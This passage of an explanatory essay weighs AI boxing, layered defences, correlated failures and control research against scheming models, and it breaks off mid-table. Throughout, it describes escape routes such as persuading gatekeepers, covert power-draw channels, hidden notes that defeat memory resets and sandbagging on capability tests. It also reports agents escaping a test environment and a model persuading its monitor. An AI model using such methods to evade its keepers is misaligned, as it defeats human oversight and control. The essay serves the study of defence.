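The games don't establish the opposite claim, that every gatekeeper fails. Yudkowsky won three of five games, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. His two defeats show that some people can resist a skilled human for two hours, but they are weak evidence of how anyone would fare against a superintelligence. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

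The stakes may explain part of the pattern. Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes ones. The gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game later said that he had been indifferent to the money and curious about Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat someone who had a strong reason outside the game to win. But if the stakes made no difference, there would still be a 30 per cent chance that Yudkowsky's three wins included both low-stakes games. The hostile wiki offers a different explanation, that Yudkowsky won against his own followers and lost to outsiders, and there were too few games to tell which explanation is right.

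It is also unclear whether real stakes would make a gatekeeper more or less likely to release the AI. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than $5,000 by releasing a dangerous AI, but might have far more to gain too, for instance if the AI seemed able to cure a dying relative.

Secrecy makes the results harder to use, because neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason for this rule is that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and conclude that they were safe. Something like this happened when *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) described a won game in detail. One reader replied that they would never do what the gatekeeper had done if they were worried about the AI, but still thought the account was convincing evidence that a boxed AI would talk its way out.

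Without the transcripts, however, nobody can tell whether a winning method would work outside the game. The hostile wiki lists one that would not, in which the AI player tells the gatekeeper that a win would draw public attention to the dangers of AI. That gives a gatekeeper who cares about those dangers a good reason to lose the game, but it would not apply to a guard at a real box. Secrecy also prevents anyone from using the defeats to train better gatekeepers.

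In *The AI Box Experiment*, a gaming forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, one participant wondered whether the games had really happened or the players had made them up. Another, who posts as Arenamontanus, knew some of the players and vouched for their sincerity, but thought somebody should run the experiment properly and publish it.

### Prisons and the single gatekeeper

Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample to the AI-box games. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet very few get out that way. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises the same doubt. It notes that the AI player seems to win about half the time, but finds it very unlikely that Yudkowsky could talk a prison guard into releasing him within a few hours.

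Prison guards are probably no harder to persuade than the people who played the game, but Arenamontanus saw a prison as a system that punishes disloyal guards and checks their decisions. A guard who opens a cell still has to get the prisoner past the front door. Byzantine Laser suggested an equivalent for AI, in which the people who control the computers and their outside links have little or no contact with the AI. Another participant pointed out that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without having the keys to their cells.

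Yudkowsky's rules leave out all these protections because he designed them to test only whether one person could refuse to release the AI. He did list some of them as variants for others to try, including a committee that has to agree and a gatekeeper who is physically able to release the AI but not authorized to. The games are therefore good evidence against letting a single person who can release the AI have a long conversation with it, an arrangement that keepers can change.

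An AI could escape even if no one had the key to its box. Arenamontanus warned that people might free it by running a program it had written or following advice that seemed harmless. The game's rules excluded this kind of escape, so its results may understate the danger. As a partial remedy, Arenamontanus suggested sending the AI's answers to someone other than the person who asks the questions, so that neither has an ordinary conversation with it.

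Defenders of the total view argue that an AI can also defeat a committee by playing its members against each other. It could promise a reward to whoever frees it first, or convince each member that another is about to give in. To a sufficiently intelligent system, a group may be only slightly harder to predict than one person. This worry is reasonable if the gap in ability is very large, but nobody has shown how large it must be before ten people who don't trust each other become as easy to manipulate as one.

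### Boxing as one precaution among several

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set out the graded view in an academic paper, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They examined ways of controlling an *oracle*, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and treated boxing as one precaution among several. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

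The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists measures from that paper and from Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity*. They work in different ways, so an AI that defeats one of them has not automatically defeated the rest:

- Physical isolation, with no control of machinery, removes the direct routes out.
- Limits on what passes between the AI and people reduce its opportunities to persuade them or to slip them harmful instructions.
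- Periodic resets of its memory make it harder to carry out a plan that takes weeks.
- A virtual world between the AI and the real one gives keepers a chance to see hostile behaviour before it does any harm.
- Encrypting parts of the AI's program makes it harder for the AI to understand and change itself.
- Shaping its motives makes it less likely to try to escape.

Each measure has an obvious counter. A patient AI could behave well in the virtual world if it suspected a test, and it could get around the memory resets by leaving notes for itself in its answers. To do both, it would have to recognise the test and hide the notes from whoever reads the answers. How much the measures help together depends on how often the AI would fail at at least one of these tasks.

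Alexey Turchin, a researcher of global risks, extended the idea in a model of *multilevel boxing*. Turchin borrowed from the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, where designers surround the reactor with successive barriers and expect some to fail. One proposed measure is a "landmine", a secret word or puzzle that stops an AI that encounters it, perhaps in a place that only an escaping AI would reach. Turchin has since said that most of these ideas are unlikely to work now that companies run many copies of a model at once and other developers publish their weights, though landmines might still be useful. These changes in how people deploy AI would weaken a box even if the AI inside were no more intelligent than before.

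The two views are less opposed than their slogans suggest. According to LessWrong's summary, an AI of human-level ability or above probably can't be boxed in the long term, but boxing may add "some degree of safety". Both can be true, since a box that fails after five years has still contained the AI until then. The gatekeeper who lost one of the expensive games still supported boxing because it seemed cheap and potentially helpful, especially for systems that are only modestly superintelligent. He said that almost everyone he had talked to about it at Yudkowsky's institute and at Oxford agreed.

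Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues more broadly against expecting a single complete solution to AI safety. If no such solution exists, rejecting each measure because it is incomplete would mean rejecting all of them. Locks and passwords are also incomplete, but people use them because they stop many intruders and slow down others. Someone who holds the total view can answer that a burglar who gets past a lock doesn't end the world, but that difference in severity makes any measure that reduces the chance of escape more valuable.

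### Who chooses the starting position

Yudkowsky has often used chess to explain how someone can be sure of losing without knowing how they will lose. A beginner playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make. Anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. By analogy, keepers should expect a superintelligence to get out of the box even when they can't say how.

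An ordinary chess game starts with equal forces, but the keepers of a box can choose a very unequal starting position. Suppose Stockfish has only a king, and a beginner has a king and queen and the first move. Greater intelligence helps a player find good moves only if they exist, and Stockfish has no line that wins or draws against correct play. A beginner who has learned the standard checkmate will therefore win every time.

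Boxes can have limits of this kind too. Yudkowsky described a harder version of his game in which the gatekeeper can end it at any moment by declaring the AI destroyed, so the AI player can count on only one sentence. He gave himself a decent chance of winning even then. A reader replied that there must be some length below which superintelligence stops helping, since even the most convincing single character would not persuade anyone of much. If that is right, some boundaries hold against any speaker, and the question is how much an AI can say before its intelligence starts to help.

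The weak point in the reply is that chess players know all the rules. A chess program with a lone king cannot win by going outside them, but a boxed AI might find a covert channel that its keepers don't know about, for example by changing how much power its computer draws. The keepers may then believe they have left the AI no way out when it still has one. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment without persuading anyone, so software routes deserve at least as much attention as the gatekeeper.

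The implications of the chess analogy therefore depend on how complicated the box is. In a complicated box with many kinds of access, the AI has many possible moves, and the more intelligent side should expect to win. A very simple box leaves so few moves that the keepers can hope to check them all.

### A box too tight to use

A participant in the gaming forum thread noted that anyone who only wants to imprison an AI can store it on a hard drive and never run it. This is the simplest way to contain an AI when the keepers set the starting conditions. But people build AI systems to use them, and any output from the box is also a possible route of escape. The objection is that a box restrictive enough to be safe will be too restrictive to be useful, so keepers will either loosen the restrictions or lose out to someone with looser ones.

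Risk builds up with use as well as over time. If each question to an oracle carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leading to an escape, the chance of at least one escape over a thousand questions is about 63 per cent. A company that sells access to its model answers far more than a thousand questions a day.

But some useful answers are very short. Suppose engineers have eight battery designs and ask the AI which to test first. The answer is one of eight possibilities, or 3 bits. A thousand such answers contain 3,000 bits, as much as 375 characters of plain text at eight bits per character. At six characters per word, the 13,000 words of Tuxedage's game against Alexei contain roughly 600,000 bits. The engineers could use their AI for years before it sent them as much information as that one game contains.

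Short answers can still do harm. The AI could choose a battery with a hidden defect, and no limit on the number of bits would prevent that, so the engineers need to be able to test the battery without relying on the AI's word. This kind of containment works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. The keepers could have a separate program check the proof inside the box and release only the verdict, so that no person reads what the AI has written. They would then know that the theorem is true, but not why, provided the checking program has no flaws.

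Much of what people want from AI doesn't have this form. An agent that manages someone's email needs access to the email, and a company that wants a model to write software will eventually run the software. For such uses, the objection is largely correct about the tightest boxes. But intermediate settings exist, so the company doesn't have to remove every limit. An agent can read email without being able to send payments, and a program can run for a week on one isolated computer before it runs on ten thousand. Each setting makes the AI somewhat less useful and removes some of its possible moves. People already make this tradeoff when they decide what a new employee may do, and they can make it for an AI too, though with less experience of what it might try.

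Commercial pressure is a harder objection to answer. A tight box mostly burdens the company's own staff and customers, while an escape could harm everyone, so a company may choose a looser box than the public would want. This is an argument for outside rules, and advocates of containment often accept that containment would need regulation to succeed.

### AIs that nobody has boxed

Even a perfect box contains only the AI inside it. If one developer confines its system and another releases a similar one, the world still has an uncontained AI. The boxed AI could use this fact to argue for its own release, a tactic that *AI-box experiment* lists for AI players. The player argues that someone will eventually build an AI without a box, so the gatekeeper should let this one out to stop the other from doing damage. A gatekeeper who accepts that the box can't contain other AIs is closer to opening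 it.

How much a box reduces expected harm depends on how likely other developers are to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one developer's AI escapes and causes a catastrophe, and that a box would cut this to 5 per cent. If everyone else's systems carry an independent risk of 20 per cent, the box lowers the total risk from 28 to 24 per cent. If they carry a risk of 90 per cent, it lowers the total only from 91 to 90.5 per cent. The objection is right that a single box achieves less when other developers are reckless, but the box still reduces the total risk unless a catastrophe from elsewhere is certain.

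A box can also create a risk that this sum leaves out. If confinement slows a careful developer down, a careless one may take the lead, and the risk from elsewhere could rise. In the first example, a rise in that risk from 20 to 25 per cent would bring the total to about 29 per cent, slightly worse than with no box. Whether the risk would rise depends on how much the box slows its owner down and whether others have to use one as well.

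Yudkowsky and Soares take the problem of other developers seriously enough to propose an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt would deal directly with the unboxed systems, which neither boxing one AI nor making it trustworthy would do by itself. However, the owners of a trustworthy AI could let it out to help defend against the others. A boxed AI can provide only the help it can give from inside the box, such as reports of security flaws that people can check and repair.

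### The capability gap that each side needs

Both sides agree that a more intelligent AI is more likely to defeat any given measure, but they disagree about how close to certain its success becomes. Suppose a box has five layers and the AI has to defeat all of them, with the same independent chance of defeating each one. The table shows what a sixth layer would add.

| AI's chance of defeating each layer | Escape with five layers | Escape with six layers | Reduction in percentage points |
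|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 83% (five times in six) | 40.2% | 33.5% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 5.9 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The extra layer helps most against a formidable AI, one that defeats each layer five times in six. Against an AI that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the sixth layer still prevents about one escape in a hundred, and many people would pay a great deal for that if an escape meant extinction. To conclude that boundaries are worthless, someone has to assume the last row of the table or something very near it. The AI would have to be so much more intelligent than its keepers that no layer they could build, including a simple physical one, would ever stop it. Some pessimists do make that assumption, and the AI Alignment Forum mentions that an AI "might discover and exploit unknown physics" to get out.

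People who favour boxes have to assume that some AI systems are capable enough to be worth containing and still fall in the upper rows. This seems likely for a while at least, because ability is uneven. A system might be better than any human at finding flaws in software but no better than a good salesperson at persuasion, in which case a software barrier would do little to contain it and a human check might do a lot. People who favour boxes must also assume that keepers can tell when a system has moved down the table. An AI that wanted to escape would have a reason to perform badly on tests of its abilities, and it could improve while confined if its keepers continued to train it.

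A keeper who considers the 90 per cent and 100 per cent rows equally likely should expect the sixth layer to lower the chance of failure by about 3 percentage points. The keeper should still expect the box to fail more than three-quarters of the time, which is a strong reason not to put such a system in it.

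## Layered defences and the ways they fail together

The calculation for a box with five or six layers multiplied the layers' failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently. Multiplying can make several mediocre layers look almost perfect together, but a common-cause failure can leave them no better than a single layer.

### Several entrances or several layers

People who doubt that defence can work often say that the attacker need only succeed once. This is correct when any one of several attacks would be enough. When an attack must get through every layer, people who favour layers are right that blocking it at one layer stops it.

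The chance that at least one defence fails is the relevant figure when several entrances each lead straight to the target, like holes in a single wall. The chance that all of them fail is the relevant figure when the defences are layered in sequence, like several walls. If ten doors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being unlocked on a given night, a burglar can get into a building with all ten on the outside on 65 per cent of nights, but into one with all ten along a single corridor on only one night in ten billion.

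Now suppose one caretaker locks all the doors, and on 10 per cent of nights forgets them all. The burglar then has a 10 per cent chance of getting into either building. This is much better than doors being left open at random for the building with ten entrances, but it removes the whole benefit of extra doors in the corridor.

An AI sandbox usually combines both arrangements. Each layer could have a hole in many places, as in the one-hole argument, and some routes may bypass several layers, such as a remote login that an administrator uses for repairs. A designer therefore has to check that every route passes through the layers, as well as counting them on a diagram.

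Blocking an attack at one layer stops it only if the attacker can't try again. Suppose there are three layers, and an attempt on any of them succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If every failure sets off an alarm and staff throw the attacker out, the attacker will need about 1,000 fresh starts, on average, to get through all three. If failures go undetected, the attacker can stay at each layer until an attempt succeeds, so the layers' delays add up instead of multiplying, and the attacker needs an average of only 30 attempts, ten per layer.

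Safety engineers often describe layers in sequence with the psychologist James Reason's *Swiss cheese model*. Each protection is a slice, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai (2025) apply the model to AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They think the field used to look for one extremely dependable solution and now relies more on defence in depth, which OpenAI lists among its core safety principles.

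Dung and Mai give an example of how much the risk depends on whether layered defences fail together. A single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time leaves a 1 per cent risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the risk is 10 per cent, ten times that of the single technique.

### What defeats seven alignment techniques

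To find out how far real techniques share their weaknesses, Dung and Mai compared seven methods of alignment, meaning methods of making an AI system behave as people intend:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF): another AI does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
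- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- *Debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alter it.
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
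- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the combined work then serves to train a stronger system.

Dung and Mai then listed seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Using published research and their own reasoning, they judged whether each technique was prone to each failure mode. They decided, for example, that very large gains in ability would defeat RLHF, because people can't rate answers they are unable to assess, but that collusion between AI systems would not, because the ratings come from humans.

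| Condition | Prone to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Abilities grow very far or very suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
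| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The three techniques that need the fewest resources to use with today's models, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this mainly to the standard training process that all three rely on. A developer who combines them has three layers of defence, but any one of the five shared failure modes could defeat all three. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes, but they would reduce performance so much that competing companies are unlikely to adopt them.

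Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, but note that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose a developer has one layer that fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second layer that fails 5 per cent of the time, and only when the first also fails, lowers the joint failure rate to 5 per cent. Adding instead a layer that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, lowers it to 2 per cent.

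The comparison can't supply such rates, because a mark in a table is not a probability. Two techniques may share a failure condition that is very unlikely to arise, and one of them may still work when it does. The count of shared failure modes also depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent within the paper. In the table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as free of the risks from pretended alignment and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to revise it.

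All seven techniques that Dung and Mai consider work at the same layer of defence, since they try to make the model itself behave well. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other measures that limit harm from a badly aligned model, though they consider these promising parts of a layered defence. A limit on outbound data doesn't depend on how a model generalises from its training, so it could still work under the one condition that threatens six of the seven techniques.

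### How a common cause limits the value of layers

Most real stacks lie somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. A simple way to model them is to suppose that some common cause occurs with probability c and defeats every layer, and that the layers otherwise fail independently, at rates p₁, p₂ and so on. The probability that all of them fail is then:

joint failure = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

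The common cause might be a stolen administrator password that works on every system, or a power cut that stops both the alarms and the electronic locks. A route that bypasses all the layers has the same effect, so c can stand for the chance that such a route is open. The cause can also be the AI itself. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, a model persuaded the monitor watching it.

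The table gives the joint failure rate for layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time when the common cause is absent.

| Number of layers | No common cause | c = 1% | c = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.01% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 1.00% | 2.00% |

If three layers have a 2 per cent chance of all failing from a common cause, the overall chance that all three fail is 2.10 per cent. Adding a fourth layer lowers this only to 2.01 per cent, while keeping three layers and halving the chance of a common-cause failure lowers it to 1.10 per cent. Adding layers cannot bring the overall chance below that of a common-cause failure.

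The second layer still removes about three-quarters of the risk that one layer leaves. A defender with two layers gains about as much from adding a third as from halving the common cause. After that, reducing the common cause makes more sense than adding layers, for example by giving each layer its own administrator and password.

Testing one layer at a time will not reveal the common cause. In the example with c at 2 per cent, each layer tested separately fails 11.8 per cent of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.16 per cent, about a thirteenth of the true rate at which all three fail together. Reliability engineers correct for this with a *beta factor*, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes as the probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. In the example it is 2 divided by 11.8, or about 17 per cent. The defender has to record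 how often the layers fail together to estimate it.

### Attacks of unequal difficulty

Layers can fail together even if they share no part, password or staff. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to stop and half are hard, and a layer misses 1 per cent of the easy ones and 19 per cent of the hard ones, or 10 per cent on average. A second layer has the same miss rates, and for any given attack the two layers fail independently.

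Two layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks jointly miss 1 per cent only if their failures are independent. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to catch and half are hard, and each layer misses 1 per cent of the easy ones and 19 per cent of the hard ones. If the layers fail independently within each group, they jointly miss 0.01 per cent of the easy attacks and 3.61 per cent of the hard ones, an average of 1.81 per cent. An attack that has got past the first layer is probably a hard one, so the second layer is more likely than usual to miss it.

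Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed the theory of this effect for programs that fail on the same inputs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends it to AI systems that write, defend and test software. The joint miss rate equals the product of the two layers' average miss rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together across attacks. In the example, that is 1 per cent plus 0.81 per cent, or 1.81 per cent. If some attacks are harder than others for both layers, the covariance is positive, and multiplying the averages makes the stack look safer than it is.

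A deliberate attacker can raise the joint miss rate from 1.81 to 3.61 per cent by using only the attacks that are hard to stop, even though neither layer has changed. The defender can lower the rate by choosing a second layer with different strengths. In the table, the first layer always misses 1 per cent of type A attacks and 19 per cent of type B, and every version of the second layer misses 10 per cent on average.

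| Second layer misses | Both miss, with equal numbers of A and B | Both miss, if the attacker picks the better type |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of A, 19% of B | 1.81% | 3.61% |
| 10% of A, 10% of B | 1.00% | 1.90% |
| 19% of A, 1% of B | 0.19% | 0.19% |

When the layers have opposite strengths, they do about five times better than independence would predict, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing one kind of attack over another. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call this *tailored diversity*: each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. In theory the joint failure rate could fall to zero, though they expect some threats to get through in practice. The defender must know what each layer tends to miss, which is hard when the attacker may find methods that nobody has seen.

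### Separately written programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions at once and accepting the majority answer. This would make the system far more reliable than any single version, as long as the versions failed on different inputs. Some advocates even thought each version could then be less reliable than usual.

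In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only if it passed 200 randomly generated test cases. They then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

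Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others gave correct results in more than 99 per cent of cases. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1 per cent of the cases, independently of the others, the chance of eight failing together on any of the million cases would have been less than one in 5,000.

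Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on a difficult problem even when they work separately. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Hardware can have shared weaknesses too. They mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three copies of a system that engineers had tripled for safety.

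The experiment refutes the general claim that separate development produces independent failures, but its rate of shared failures doesn't apply directly to an AI sandbox. The 27 programs were written from the same specification, so they were probably more alike than a firewall and a human reviewer would be. The inputs were also random, whereas an attacker would search for inputs that defeat several layers.

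Littlewood and Strigini note that, despite the programs' shared failures, the combined systems in such experiments were still much more reliable, on average, than single versions. In a wider review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence of some gain but no agreement on its size.

AI systems also appear to fail together. According to Ghanem, two studies in 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial shared failures. Yang found that two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of a set of dangerous actions, none of which had been adapted to defeat the safeguards. Both judges missed the same 5.2 per cent of the actions, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if they failed independently. An AI judge and a layer of fixed rules came close to failing independently.

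Adding a second AI judge may therefore halve the miss rate, but developers should not expect it to cut the rate by nine-tenths. A layer that works differently may reduce the rate more, even if it is no better than the second judge on its own.

### One strong layer or several weak ones

A defender has limited money and staff time, and so may have to choose between one strong layer and several weak ones. Some people in AI safety argue for the strong layer when the adversary is very capable. Such an adversary can study each weak layer and aim at its weakest point, and beyond some level of skill, each extra layer barely slows it down. A home firewall, an antivirus program and a password rule will stop many criminals, but a state intelligence agency could get past them all.

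Suppose five weak layers cost as much as one strong one. An ordinary criminal defeats each weak layer 10 per cent of the time and the strong layer 1 per cent of the time. For the agency, the figures are 90 and 20 per cent. If the weak layers fail independently, the criminal gets past all five once in 100,000 attempts, so against the criminal they are far better than the strong layer. The agency gets past all five 59 per cent of the time, so against the agency the strong layer is the better purchase.

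This comparison favours the weak layers because it assumes they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report a common objection to redundancy in security, that an attacker who can defeat one system will have no trouble defeating two copies of it. If the agency has a single method that defeats all five weak layers 90 per cent of the time, those layers leave the defender with a 90 per cent risk, compared with 20 per cent for the alternative.

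Extra layers also make a system more complicated, which makes it harder to check for mistakes and can give an intruder new ways in. Suppose three independent layers each fail 10 per cent of the time, for a joint rate of 0.1 per cent. The defender adds a fourth, a monitoring program that can read everything in the system. It also fails 10 per cent of the time, and there is a separate 1 per cent chance that an intruder can use it to bypass the other layers. The joint rate rises to about 1.01 per cent, ten times what it was before.

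Safety engineers usually reply that having several barriers is no reason to weaken any of them. They add a second barrier because even an excellent one sometimes fails. The operators of a nuclear plant with a strong containment building, for example, still want an emergency plan. On this view, the defender should build the strong layer first, then add whatever different kinds of layers the remaining budget allows.

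A defender may also be wrong about which layer is strong. Suppose a layer fails only 0.1 per cent of the time if its design is sound, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the design has an unnoticed flaw that makes it always fail. Its overall chance of failure is then about 5.1 per cent. Adding an independent second layer that fails half the time would cut the chance that both fail to about 2.5 per cent, a large gain from a layer that looks useless by comparison. The same reasoning applies to a safety argument that seems conclusive.

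Weak layers can also delay an intruder or set off an alarm, which gives the defender a chance to respond. Spending more on a single layer usually brings diminishing returns. A company that has already hired the best available engineers for its sandbox may gain little by hiring more, and could instead spend the money on reviewers who check the AI's requests for access.

The case for one strong layer is therefore convincing when the alternative is a stack of similar weak ones, particularly if the strong layer is simple enough to check thoroughly. It is much less convincing as a reason to rely on that layer alone. People may also keep adding easy layers because the central problem, making a very capable AI trustworthy, is so hard. That would be a bad way to divide their effort, but it wouldn't make the extra layers less protective.

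### A network that stopped one generation of models

A layer's failure rate also depends on who is attacking it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an example in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest AISI had built to test AI models' hacking abilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

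| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network's failure rate went from zero in tests of an older model to 100 per cent in tests of two newer ones. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74 to 100 per cent, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it clearly rose. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the British AI minister had not expected a solution until the following year.

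Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore measured the network's passive defences, somewhat weakened, without two other layers that a real company might have. The median run took 15 hours, which would have given a security team time to detect and remove the intruder, but the test gives no evidence of how often a team would succeed.

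The conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but neither the result nor the trend since the spring is reassuring. AISI regards its findings as a conservative estimate of the models' abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an attack on a small, weakly defended AISI network in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. That network had no active defenders either.

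When a more capable model arrives, failure rates rise more for some layers than for others. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a set of tests on real software and hardware, success on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17 to 39 per cent, and neither model solved any "elite" challenges, the top category. A defender whose layers resemble the easy challenges would have lost much more protection from the change of model than one whose layers resemble the elite ones.

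A more capable attacker affects a stack of similar layers in much the same way as a harder type of attack, because it raises all the failure rates at once. Suppose three independent software barriers each fail 10 per cent of the time against one generation of models and 60 per cent of the time against the next. Each barrier then fails six times as often, but the chance that all three fail together rises 216-fold, from 0.1 to 21.6 per cent. A defender who had tested the stack only against the older generation would underestimate the joint failure rate by that factor.

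Replacing one of the three barriers with a layer that doesn't depend on the attacker's hacking skill would reduce the jump. For instance, staff might have to plug in a cable by hand before any data can leave, and might plug it in when they shouldn't 10 per cent of the time, whichever model is inside. The joint failure rate against the newer generation would then be 3.6 per cent, provided that the model can't persuade the staff to connect the cable.

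## Control research: planning to use an AI that may be hostile

Control researchers want a company's safeguards as a whole to give the same protection whether its AI is friendly or hostile, so that the company can use the AI without knowing its intentions. A cable that staff have to plug in by hand is one safeguard that works this way. In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), the two researchers discuss how to ensure that AI systems could not take over the world even if they were trying to.

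### Worst-case intentions and limited abilities

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did much to start control research. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, by Redwood's Shlegeris and Greenblatt, deals with *scheming*, in which an AI hides hostile aims while it looks for a chance to seize power. A developer can defend against this with alignment work, which tries to ensure that the model isn't scheming, and control work, which tries to ensure that a scheming model couldn't get past the safeguards. Scheming can cause a catastrophe only if both defences fail.

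Control researchers make an all-or-nothing assumption about the AI's intentions and graded assumptions about its abilities, permissions and opportunities. They suppose that it will work against every safeguard, but that what it can do is limited. Yudkowsky does the opposite in his omnipotence test, where he supposes that the AI has unlimited power and asks whether its motives would still be safe.

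Control researchers assume the worst about a model in order to test safeguards, as a bank plans for a dishonest clerk. The assumption is not an estimate of how likely scheming is. The risk from scheming is the probability that the model is scheming multiplied by the probability that a scheming model causes a catastrophe. Control researchers try to estimate and reduce the second probability.

Control researchers concentrate on a model's abilities because these are easier to test than its intentions. A model that behaves well in a test may have good intentions, or it may have recognised the test. A team of people tests the safeguards by playing the hostile AI and searching for ways to cause an unacceptable outcome using the model's abilities. If the team is at least as good at this as the model and still fails, the model would probably fail too.

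Such a test can still underestimate the risk, for example if the model has hidden some of its abilities. If a test put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1 per cent, Redwood Research would guess that the real figure was more like 5 to 20 per cent. With a 25 per cent chance that the model is scheming, the overall risk would be about 1 to 5 per cent.

### Ten harmful acts or one

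The value of imperfect oversight depends heavily on how many harmful acts the AI needs to commit to reach its goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each act, and that the company shuts the AI down at the first catch. An AI that needs only one act has an 80 per cent chance of finishing undetected, while one that needs ten has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8 to the power 10).

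Catching the AI helps only if someone responds. In the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, an alert did not stop the run by OpenAI's agents. The last column of the table assumes the company responds to half of its catches and lets the AI continue after the others.

| Harmful acts needed | AI finishes, if every catch brings a response | AI finishes, if half of catches do |
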